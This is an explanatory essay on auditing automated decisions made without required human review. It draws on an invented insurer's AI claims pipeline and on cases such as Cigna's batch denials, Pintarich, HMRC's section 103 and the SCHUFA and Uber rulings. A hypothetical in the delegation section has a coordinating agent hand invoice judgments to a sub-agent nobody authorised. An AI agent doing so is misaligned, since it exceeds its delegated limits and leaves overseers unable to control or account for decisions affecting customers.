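# Auditing automated decisions made without human review, and whether later review repairs them

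## Decisions that no person reviewed, and approvals given later

Insurers, public agencies and software teams let programs make decisions that a law, contract or internal rule requires a person to check. Sometimes the refusal letter goes out, the benefit stops or the new code runs without that check, and a person signs afterwards or never signs at all. An auditor who finds such a decision has to work out what went wrong, how much it matters and whether a late signature changes anything.

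In an invented case, the refusals example, an insurer uses a coordinating AI agent to process claims. The agent is a program that plans a task and carries it out over several steps with little human direction. For each claim, it assigns sub-agents to extract the facts from the documents, score the claim's eligibility and send the customer a letter. The insurer's policy requires a claims officer to approve every refusal before the letter is sent. In one month the insurer sends 10,000 refusals, and a routing fault lets 2,000 of them go out without this approval. When the insurer finds the fault, a manager approves all 2,000 in 100 minutes, an average of three seconds each.

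### Real counterparts of the example

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a working arrangement of agents called Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work, and other agents check the customer's coverage, the weather on the day, signs of fraud and the amount to pay. The last agent writes a summary for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. Less than five minutes pass between when the customer files a claim and this final human review.

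Rules that reserve denials for people are also common. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (the body of US state insurance regulators), covers 93 health insurers. Of the 76 that answered for individual major medical policies, 52 used, planned or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations (an insurer's consent to a treatment before it happens). Only nine used, planned or were exploring it for denials, and four of those had such a system in production. Several companies wrote that their vendors may automate only approvals and that a human makes every denial. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a routing fault could still let a denial go out without human review despite such a policy.

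An approval every three seconds is plausible. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to former employees, a program compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna also says that the system does not use artificial intelligence to review claims. That hardly matters for an audit, because a fixed list can produce a refusal just as an AI model can. Unlike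 the manager in the invented case, who signs afterwards, Cigna's doctors signed before the denial reached the patient.

### The terms

An *automated decision* is an outcome that takes effect for someone because a program produced it, whether or not a rule required a person to check it. All 2,000 refusals that never went to an officer fit this definition. The other 8,000 may also fit it, depending on what the officers did before approving them.

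An *automated subordinate* is a program or AI agent to which a person, an organisation or another program has delegated a decision. Subordinates can form a chain. The insurer delegated its claims to the coordinating agent, which delegated eligibility to the scoring sub-agent. The score behind each refusal therefore came from a program two steps removed from the staff.

The *deployment pipeline* is the sequence of automated and human steps that a decision or a software change passes through before it takes effect. For a refusal, the steps are extraction, scoring, the officer's approval and the letter. The routing fault removed the officer's approval but did not affect the other steps, so a customer could not have told from the letter that the approval was missing.

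In *prior review*, a person examines a decision before it takes effect, as the insurer's policy required. In *later review*, a person examines or approves the decision after it has taken effect. By the time the manager opened the list, customers had their letters, and some may already have paid a bill themselves or given up on the claim.

A *rubber stamp* is an approval given without an examination that could have changed the result. It can come before or after the decision takes effect. Three seconds is not enough time to read a claim file, so the manager's approvals look like rubber stamps. The pace alone does not prove this, because the manager might have studied the claims the day before and only entered the approvals during those 100 minutes.

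A *process defect* is a failure to make a decision in the way a rule requires, such as skipping a review, whether or not the result is right. An *outcome error* is a result that is wrong under the facts and rules that applied. A *cure*, which the manager was attempting, is a later step that removes the consequences of a process defect, so that the decision stands as if the insurer had made it properly.

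### Right results from a defective process, and wrong ones from a proper process

Suppose one of the 2,000 customers let the insurance lapse in March and claimed for a loss in May. The refusal is correct, and any officer who opened the file would have refused too. There is still a process defect, because nobody opened the file, but there is no outcome error.

The opposite happened to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose case ProPublica followed. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that his doctor had ordered on suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency, and the refusal came out of the batch system. He appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, on the ground that the records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the test was the means of documenting one. An independent reviewer outside the company then found the test medically necessary,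 seven months after the blood draw, and Cigna paid. The second denial had the thing that the first one lacked, a doctor who took up the individual case and gave a reason, and it was still wrong in the independent reviewer's judgment. (The second doctor did not respond to ProPublica, so how closely he read the file remains open.)

An auditor therefore has to count process defects and outcome errors separately. The refusals example contains at least 2,000 process defects. The number of outcome errors is unknown, and they may be anywhere among the 10,000 refusals, including the 8,000 that officers approved on time. Unless someone had read the claims, the insurer would be guessing if it announced either that 2,000 refusals were wrong or that the skipped review did no harm because the refusals were correct.

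Rules on process exist partly because a person would easily notice some errors that a program does not detect. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas in 2016 replaced a nurse's home visit with an algorithm that set the hours of care for disabled residents. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems", a mistake a nurse would have seen at once. The agency admitted in court that it had failed to detect the errors that the residents' side found, and that in many instances it lacked the expertise to do so.

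### Audit, appeal and monitoring

An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria. The fullest current definition is in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards. The criteria are the requirements to be met, and ISO accepts an organisation's own policies as criteria, as well as statutes and regulations. The evidence consists of records, statements and other verifiable information. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and finds conformity or nonconformity. Auditors may work inside the organisation or come from a customer, a certification body or a regulator. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have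 the competence the subject requires.

The first criterion is the insurer's own rule that a claims officer must approve every refusal before the letter goes out. The log of approvals and letters shows 2,000 nonconformities in 10,000 refusals, or 20%. The manager's approvals do not lower that number, because they came after the letters. To learn whether the refusals were right, the auditor needs a second criterion, the terms of the customers' insurance, and someone has to check claims against those terms.

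Running the agents again is no substitute for that reading. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 topics under eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' choice. Human coders also make mistakes, but the result suggests that repeated agreement should not be treated as proof. If the scoring sub-agent refused the same 2,000 claims a second time, the auditor would learn that it is consistent, but not whether the refusals were correct.

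All of this depends on records. Calo and Citron note that earlier automated benefit systems in the United States lacked audit trails, which made it hard for people who challenged a decision to find the reason for it. If the insurer's pipeline does not record who approved what and when, an auditor cannot even arrive at the figure of 2,000. The auditor's independence matters just as much. The manager cannot audit their own approvals, and Project Nemo's "audit agent" does not perform an audit in this sense, because it is part of the pipeline that prepares the decision.

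An appeal decides one person's case and starts only if that person objects. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a presentation for the American Medical Association, cites figures from the health research organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied prior authorizations, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 117 were appealed, about 96 of them successfully, and 883 were not appealed.

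The error rate among the 1,000 denials is just under 10% if all 883 unappealed denials were correct, and about 82% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Both figures count every successful appeal as an outcome error, which may overstate the errors, since new documents may have decided some of those appeals. People with strong cases probably appeal more readily, which would put the true rate below 82%, but doctors in a survey that Carroll cites gave other reasons for not appealing, including lack of resources and the urgency of care. The appeal figures cannot narrow the range, but an auditor can by sampling the 883. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial from its batch system, according to a company document that ProPublica saw. At that rate, 100 of the insurer's 2,000 customers would come forward.

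Monitoring tracks a few chosen signals continuously while the pipeline runs. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions dashboards that compare its AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes so that staff notice deviations early. One insurer in the NAIC survey described tools that track the timing of human decisions to detect people who rely too readily on the machine's suggestions. In the refusals example, a simple daily comparison of refusal letters with officers' approvals would have exposed the fault on the first day.

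A monitor of that kind cannot detect, though, when the rules themselves send too few cases to a person. Yorke applied one rule to all eight set-ups, under which any output scoring below 0.99 would go to a human. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, while accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Part of the spread in flagged cases may come from the way the procedure reads the score when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even so, an insurer could reword a prompt and end up sending fewer cases to review without the dashboard showing any fault. An audit covers a limited period and usually a sample of cases, as the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines explained, but an auditor can examine the routing rule as well as the cases it produced.

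### Four questions about the 2,000 refusals

When an insurer's automated system refuses a customer and a manager approves the refusal later, it can be unclear who made the decision. The scoring sub-agent produced the result, the coordinating agent passed it on, the insurer set up both agents, and the manager signed the approval. Who made the decision determines who has to give the customer reasons and whose authority the refusal rests on.

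After the manager's 100 minutes, all 10,000 refusals carry a person's approval, but an approval in a log doesn't show whether that person read the case carefully or didn't read it at all. An auditor has to ask whether anyone reviewed the refusals, including the officers' 8,000.

Whether the missing review affected the outcome is also unclear. An officer would have made the same decision for the customer with the lapsed insurance. Another customer's claim may have depended on a disputed invoice, and an officer might well have paid the claim. Legal and audit tests differ in how likely a different result must be before the missing review matters.

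The manager who later approved the refusals may have had full authority to do so and still not have looked at any of them. If the insurer had instead given each claim to someone who started from the documents and was free to pay it, the customers would have received something closer to the review they missed, though weeks late.

These questions are pressing now because software handles a growing number of cases from start to finish. Allianz reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims went through fully automated processing in 2025. In such a pipeline, people see only the cases that the software routes to them, so a routing fault can result in a refusal that no person sees.

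## Who has decided when a program decides

A refusal issued without human review can have either of two defects. In some cases, nobody with the power to refuse the claim made a decision, and the organisation sent out a program's output as though somebody had. In others, there was valid authority to decide, but the organisation skipped a check that its rules required. In both cases, the log contains a letter with no approval before it.

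The insurer's defect in the refusals example depends on how it worded its delegations. If only claims officers may refuse a claim and the agents may only recommend, nobody with authority had refused the 2,000 claims when the letters went out. If the claims system may refuse claims and the officer's approval is an added safeguard, the system had the authority to refuse them and only the review is missing. A policy that just says an officer "must approve" every refusal could fit either case, so an auditor also needs to read the delegations.

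A missing review is easier to repair than missing authority, because a decision exists and someone was entitled to make it. An officer can check the refusal against the file and confirm or reverse it. When authority is missing, even a careful review doesn't repair the refusal unless the reviewer has the power to refuse the claim. Someone with that power must decide the claim for the first time or adopt the earlier act as their own (ratification), or a legislature must supply the authority.

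### Statutes that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Some statutes settle who has decided with a deeming provision, a clause that treats one thing as if it were another. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to make decisions that the Secretary could make. The Act then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions for the Secretary of State, a government minister, as long as one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating it.

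A person whose benefit stops under either Act knows whose decision to challenge, and the department cannot disown the result by blaming the software. Both provisions have conditions, so an auditor should ask to see the arrangement that covers the program and find out who controls it or which officer is responsible for it. A program that a team started using on its own initiative may fall outside the provision.

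### A conclusion that nobody reached

No such provision helped Joseph Pintarich in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich should pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest.

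Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, which produced a letter dated 8 December. It said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Celantano had not read the letter. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which relied on the letter, and paid on the due date. The tax office still wanted the rest of the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it. Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest, and could not decide the matter again.

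Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter, but he lost. They held that a decision to waive the interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. He also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The letter therefore announced a decision that nobody had made, and the tax office remained free to make a less generous one. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought it was unlikely to happen very often.

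Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling the request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong text and signs it without checking, but has still made a decision. A dog catcher who issues a tax demand would not be making a decision, because he has no authority over tax. Kerr added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when programs already make some decisions without any human thought.

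The majority's test is a general description with exceptions, so it does not require thought for every decision. They discussed an earlier case in which the Shire of Broome received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one, it refused the other, even without considering the refusal separately. Pintarich's letter came from an unusual mismatch between an officer and a template, but Kerr has the stronger argument about how often the problem will arise. A recipient cannot see whether anyone reached a conclusion before the letter went out, and the more letters programs write, the less often anyone will have done so.

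A court applying the majority's test to the 2,000 refusals might find that no decisions were made before the manager signed. On Kerr's approach, the refusals would be decisions from the day the customers received them. Pintarich's case shows that an institution can use the majority's view to withdraw a favourable answer, even though that view seems to protect people whom a program refuses. Johnson and Harradine (2024) warn in *The adequacy of judicial review* that someone who wants a court to review an automated decision may first have to show that there was one. *Pintarich* does not quite settle that point, because the judges were asking whether the tax office had already used its power and found the precedents on reviewability of little help.

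### How Parliament rescued HMRC's automatic notices

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, had a different problem because statutes gave certain tasks to "an officer". Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, as quoted in Ross Martin's *computer not permitted to issue penalties*, lets an authorised officer impose a penalty of the amount that is "in his opinion" correct or appropriate. Khan Properties filed its company tax return on 16 May 2017, more than six weeks late, and received a penalty notice. According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the notice came from a department and named no officer, although it used the word "I".

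The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held in 2017 that section 100 requires a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC". The penalty did not meet this requirement because a computer had made the assessment automatically. PwC's *penalties for late filing of returns* notes that social security law, by contrast, has specific provisions on the use of computers. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* recounts that the Court of Appeal had already had considerable doubts in *Donaldson* in 2016 about penalty notices from a computer programmed to follow a general policy, but did not need to decide the point.

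RPC's *Expion* describes a 2018 case in which HMRC wrote that it could not provide a named person because its computer systems had issued the penalties automatically. The tribunal found no evidence that an authorised officer had determined the penalties, and allowed the company's appeal.

Meanwhile, the tribunal had also cancelled penalties against two individuals, Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw. Their cases concerned section 8 of the same Act, which requires people to file a return if "an officer of the Board" gives them notice. The judge decided both cases on paper and observed that HMRC's standard notice named no officer and used "we" where an officer might have written "I". HMRC appealed and won on this point. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that the notice need not identify an officer, but an officer must have authorised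 it. HMRC had to prove that authority, with more evidence if the taxpayer disputed it. The ruling made automated notices workable but did not directly answer the point in *Khan Properties* about a penalty that depends on an officer's opinion.

The government had already decided not to rely on the courts. On 31 October 2019, less than three weeks before the hearing in *Rogers and Shaw*, a minister announced the legislation that became section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. The section allows HMRC to do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. Its examples include notices to file and penalties under section 100. Parliament enacted it on 22 July 2020 but treated it as always having been in force. Taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020 kept the benefit of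 their rulings unless a higher court overturned them.

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), HMRC's system recorded sending Marano a notice to file in April 2013, and he missed the deadline. In 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added late-filing penalties of £574,422. When he required HMRC to prove that officers had been involved, it produced a microfiche record and entries from its computer system, but did not explain how any officer had authorised the notice.

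The Upper Tribunal found this evidence insufficient and would have allowed Marano's appeal under the rule in *Rogers and Shaw*. It would not assume that HMRC's own computers had sent the notice, because the earlier case had revealed outsourcing. Section 103 changed the result because HMRC no longer had to prove that an officer had authorised the automated process, only that the notice was its own. On Marano's further appeal, the Court of Appeal described its question as whether HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement. It said it was not concerned with whether the section would allow a process without any human involvement.

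The new law did not require anyone at HMRC to look at Marano's notice again, and there was no more evidence of an officer's involvement after July 2020 than before. Parliament had removed the defect by changing what the law required. An auditor who examined such notices today could report that they were valid under section 103, but not that an officer had reviewed them. The insurer can rewrite its policy for future claims, but it cannot retroactively remove the need for an officer in the 2,000 refusals.

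### Passing a decision down the chain

Public law has an older rule that a delegate may not delegate further without permission. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains the concern behind it. If a statute gives a decision to a particular person and that person hands it to someone else, the person the statute chose does not make the decision and may escape responsibility for the result.

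Ministers cannot personally take every decision that statutes assign to them, so English law treats a decision by a properly authorised official in the department as the minister's own. This is the Carltona principle, named after *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). It differs from ordinary delegation because the official acts as the minister, who remains responsible for the decision. Sales warns against assuming that the principle extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person also permits "delegation" to a program.

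Suppose a public agency uses the same arrangement of agents as the insurer, and the coordinating agent hands all disputed invoices to a new sub-agent that nobody at the agency has authorised. This sub-agent marks each invoice as genuine or false, and the scoring sub-agent refuses every claim with an invoice marked false.

Courts have accepted that the rule against further delegation allows decision-makers to take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. Copying a date from an invoice is help of that kind. Here, however, the marking of the invoice determined the refusal, so the coordinating agent delegated part of the decision, which its instructions did not permit.

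The Carltona principle does not justify the arrangement either, because it requires proper authorisation and no official had authorised the new sub-agent. The principle might cover the coordinating agent, which the agency chose and set up. One could argue that a department controls its software at least as closely as its junior staff, so the minister should answer for both in the same way.

A deeming provision might cover a sub-agent's decision, depending on the wording of the arrangement and where the sub-agent runs. If the sub-agent runs inside the agency's system, a broad arrangement could include it. If the coordinating agent used an outside company's service, the agency would struggle to show that the Secretary controlled the program or that an officer was responsible for operating it.

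Evidence would also be a problem. In Marano's case the First-tier Tribunal inferred that officers had authorised the notice because people must have programmed the computer. It did not find it credible that an artificial intelligence in 2013 was "capable of deciding its own parameters". The Upper Tribunal rejected the inference as speculation even for that older system. The inference is weaker still for an agent that chooses its own sub-agents, since the people who programmed it may not know which ones it chose. An auditor should therefore compare the sub-agents that ran with the ones that someone authorised.

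### Whether software can be an agent in law

Developers call these programs agents, but the word has a narrower meaning in law. A legal agent acts on behalf of a principal and can create rights and duties between the principal and third parties. The agent and the principal both agree to the relationship, and the agent owes the principal duties, such as staying within its instructions. Software cannot consent to a role or owe a duty, and the law does not generally recognise it as a person. A similar problem arises in Australian law on public office. Johnson and Harradine explain that an "officer of the Commonwealth" is someone whom the Commonwealth appoints and can remove, and who accepts an office and a salary. They find it difficult to see how a computer system could fit that description.

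If software is only a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for its output. The insurer cannot blame the scoring sub-agent for a refusal. The coordinating agent cannot sub-delegate either, because it never held any legal power to pass on. Whether the sub-agent was authorised therefore depends on whether a person with authority chose to use it for that task. Where a rule requires a person's judgment, the tool cannot supply it, so an auditor has to find the person who did.

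Written limits on what each program may do and when it must stop can still be useful to an insurer. They help staff control the program and give an auditor something to test. They do not make the program a legal agent, and the insurer does not stop being responsible to its customers just because the program breached them.

### Responsibility without discretion

Deeming provisions and the tool view both make it clear who is responsible. Neither necessarily shows that anyone used a discretion, meaning a power to choose between outcomes in the light of the individual case. The argument for keeping the two apart runs as follows:

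1. A deeming provision treats a program's output as an official's decision.
2. The output then has the same legal standing as a decision that the official made personally, and no better.
3. An official who has a discretion must consider individual circumstances and be prepared to depart from a general policy. An official who applies a policy blindly may act unlawfully, even though the decision is plainly theirs.
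4. A program can apply a fixed rule to every case and give nobody the chance to make an exception.
5. An official can therefore be responsible for an automated decision in which nobody exercised the discretion.

The third premise already holds in law for human decisions. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary had rubber-stamped other people's advice. The decision was in his name, but he had not made up his own mind. Automated cancellations of Australian welfare payments have since raised the same problem with software.

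The best objection is to the second premise. A legislature that lets a computer use a discretionary power presumably knows that the computer will not consider each case as a person would. Requiring a person to do so anyway would undo what the legislature allowed. Section 103 supports this objection, because it expressly covers the section 100 penalties whose amount depends on an officer's opinion. Requiring an officer to form that opinion in every case would defeat much of the purpose of including them. On this reading, Parliament removed the need for the individual opinion as well as for the officer.

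The objection is persuasive where the legislature has named the discretionary power that a computer may use. It is weaker for a general provision such as section 6A, which still has many uses if it does not cover discretion, because many benefit decisions follow directly from a date, an age or an income. A duty to consider individual cases does not rule out automation either. Officials may adopt a general policy if they remain willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception, and a program can apply that policy and send unusual cases to a person who is free to depart from it. The argument therefore holds unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and an auditor should not treat a deeming provision as proof that anyone exercised a discretion.

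This matters more in some cases than in others. In Marano's case, the First-tier Tribunal noted that statute fixed the penalties, so an officer had little to weigh in setting the amounts. There was also little to weigh for the customer in the refusals example whose insurance had lapsed before the loss. But the customer with the disputed invoice needed someone to judge the evidence, and the insurer's responsibility for the refusal does not show that anyone did.

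## What separates a human review from a rubber stamp

Even if the claim with the disputed invoice was among the 8,000 that went to an officer, the approval in the log doesn't show that anyone weighed the evidence. An auditor therefore needs a definition of review that requires more than a person taking part.

In a real prior review, someone with the authority and competence to decide differently examines the underlying evidence, takes enough time over it and forms their own view before the decision takes effect. If even one of these conditions is missing, a wrong refusal can get through.

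### The conditions of a real review

Suppose an officer reads every claim carefully and thinks the insurer should pay some of them, but her screen offers only a "confirm" button and a comment box that nobody checks. She lacks the authority to change the result. Formal authority may not help if the reviewer doesn't know about it or is afraid to use it. Celantano, the Australian tax officer, wrongly believed that he could not waive so much of Pintarich's interest. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises early advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

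A reviewer needs competence as well as authority. An officer with full authority may review a refused claim for water damage under a policy that covers only sudden leaks. If she doesn't know whether the corrosion described in the plumber's report takes days or years to develop, she can't tell whether the refusal is right. She also needs to know something about the program, such as how often it makes mistakes.

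Another officer knows plumbing well but sees only the extraction sub-agent's summary of the claim. The sub-agent misread "03/04" as 4 March instead of 3 April, so the claim appears to predate the customer's insurance, which began on 1 April. The refusal follows from the summary, so the officer won't find the mistake however closely she reads the summary. A claims professional who relied only on the summary from Project Nemo's last agent would be in the same position.

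If the insurer gives a competent officer the whole file but expects her to review ten claims a minute, she has six seconds for each. That may be enough to see that a policy had lapsed, but not to compare a disputed invoice with photographs and a builder's estimate. A single minimum review time for all refusals would therefore be too long for some claims and too short for others.

An officer can have the file, the training and enough time and still not form her own view. For example, she may see that the scoring sub-agent has treated the invoice as probably false, accept this as established, and read the documents only to find support for it. She has to be willing to pay the claim if the documents persuade her, even if she has seen the score. Experiments have measured how well people do this after seeing a machine's answer.

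Suppose the manager in the refusals example had spent an hour on each of the 2,000 claims, with the documents open and free to pay any of them. This would have taken about a year of full-time work, and it would not have been a rubber stamp. It still would not have been the review that the insurer's policy required, because the customers had already received their letters.

### When a score is already the decision

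Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make the decision if a contract with the person requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

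In its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman the court called OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

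The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score did not count as a decision, OQ could not get the explanation that she is entitled to under the GDPR. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have the information to provide one.

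The insurer's scoring sub-agent could be in a similar position. If officers refuse nearly every low-scoring claim because of its score, a court could treat the score as the decision, even for the 8,000 refusals the officers approved on time. The comparison isn't exact, because the insurer controls both the score and the refusal and could explain them together. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judgment depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. An auditor would need the same kind of finding about the officers.

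Even without a real review, the 2,000 refusals could still be lawful under the GDPR, for example if the insurer shows that it needs automated decisions to perform its contracts. It would then owe customers the safeguards. The insurer's own policy allows no such exception.

### Tests in the UK, California and the EU's AI Act

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, says the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, but the limits are tighter for decisions involving sensitive information such as health data.

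The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) what makes human review of automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer must act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. People who only designed the system do not count as reviewers, because their work ended long before anyone made a claim.

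The ICO's companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, the safeguard people can request after an automated decision. The manager's approvals came too late to count as involvement, and they would hardly qualify as intervention, which also requires a review that could change the result.

The draft's definition of a decision is narrower than an auditor might expect. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and a program rejects the others, the ICO regards the choice as a human's, because the program evaluates nothing about the customer. For the same reason, the British provisions might not cover a refusal that follows directly from the date a customer's insurance lapsed. The refusal would still breach the insurer's policy if no officer had approved it.

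ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to publish the final guidance in the summer, with a statutory code to take effect no earlier than 2027. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance is therefore probably still a draft, and its criteria could change.

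California's regulations on automated decision technology, made under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these elements is missing, the business has used the technology in place of human decision-making. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

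Under all of these rules, human involvement determines whether extra duties apply, so companies have a reason to describe their process as human-reviewed and auditors have a reason to check that description. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of every system that the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a recruitment system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand and critically assess its output, and to disregard or reverse it. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment.

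None of these tests sets a minimum review time for each case, so an auditor has to work out from the cases themselves how long a reviewer needs to read and consider the relevant information.

### People whom the reviewer never sees

A careful reviewer at the end of a process can still leave many people without a review. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a program ranks them, and a manager reads the top 50 applications. The manager may meet every condition for those 50, but the program alone rejected the other 950.

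Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse this problem in decisions with several stages. They warn that an organisation can automate decisions for some people even if its process generally includes adequate human input, and that an early automated step can rule out an outcome before any person takes part. Both make it unsafe to judge a process by its last stage. In the refusals example, a sub-agent might wrongly close some claims as "incomplete" before they reached the officers. Those customers would go unpaid, while the log of refusals would look perfect.

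The ICO collected evidence from about 30 British employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and published its findings in March 2026. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions. They told the regulator that hiring managers had to look at the scores and choose candidates themselves.

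The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers prioritised the highest scorers and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of the lowest. They rubber-stamped the low scores or did nothing about them. The report describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. He has been trained to review everyone, but he only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked on each one.

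The manager had the authority, the evidence and correct instructions. Part of the difficulty was the number of applications. When many people applied, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on the scores. A manager who wants to fill one post also has little reason to read the answers of someone the program ranked last. An auditor who sampled only successful candidates would find careful reviews and miss this problem.

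Splitting cases between human reviewers and software can also protect the people affected. Some US health insurers say they automate approvals and send every denial to a human, the reverse of what the ICO saw in recruitment. An auditor therefore has to establish whose cases humans reviewed, as well as how many.

### Uber's reviews and Cigna's doctors

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case against Uber, which said that people were involved in its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber deactivated the accounts after concluding that the drivers had committed fraud, and that the drivers lost a significant part of their income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the deactivations final.

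According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected Uber's reliance on human review, finding on the facts that the reviews were only "a symbolic act". It also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. The ruling supports defining human review by what reviewers do, because the presence of staff did not take the deactivations outside Article 22. An auditor would also need to find out which condition the reviews failed, because better access to the evidence would not help a reviewer who has no authority to keep an account open.

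In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". This finding applied to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and to both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber has appealed and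 that no court has yet given a final decision.

Cigna's PxDx system, which matches procedures with diagnoses, is a better test of the definition because doctors with authority and medical training signed the denials before patients received them. By ProPublica's account, the doctors signed without opening the files and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, so the reviews failed on both evidence and time. The doctors could hardly have formed their own view of a patient's case.

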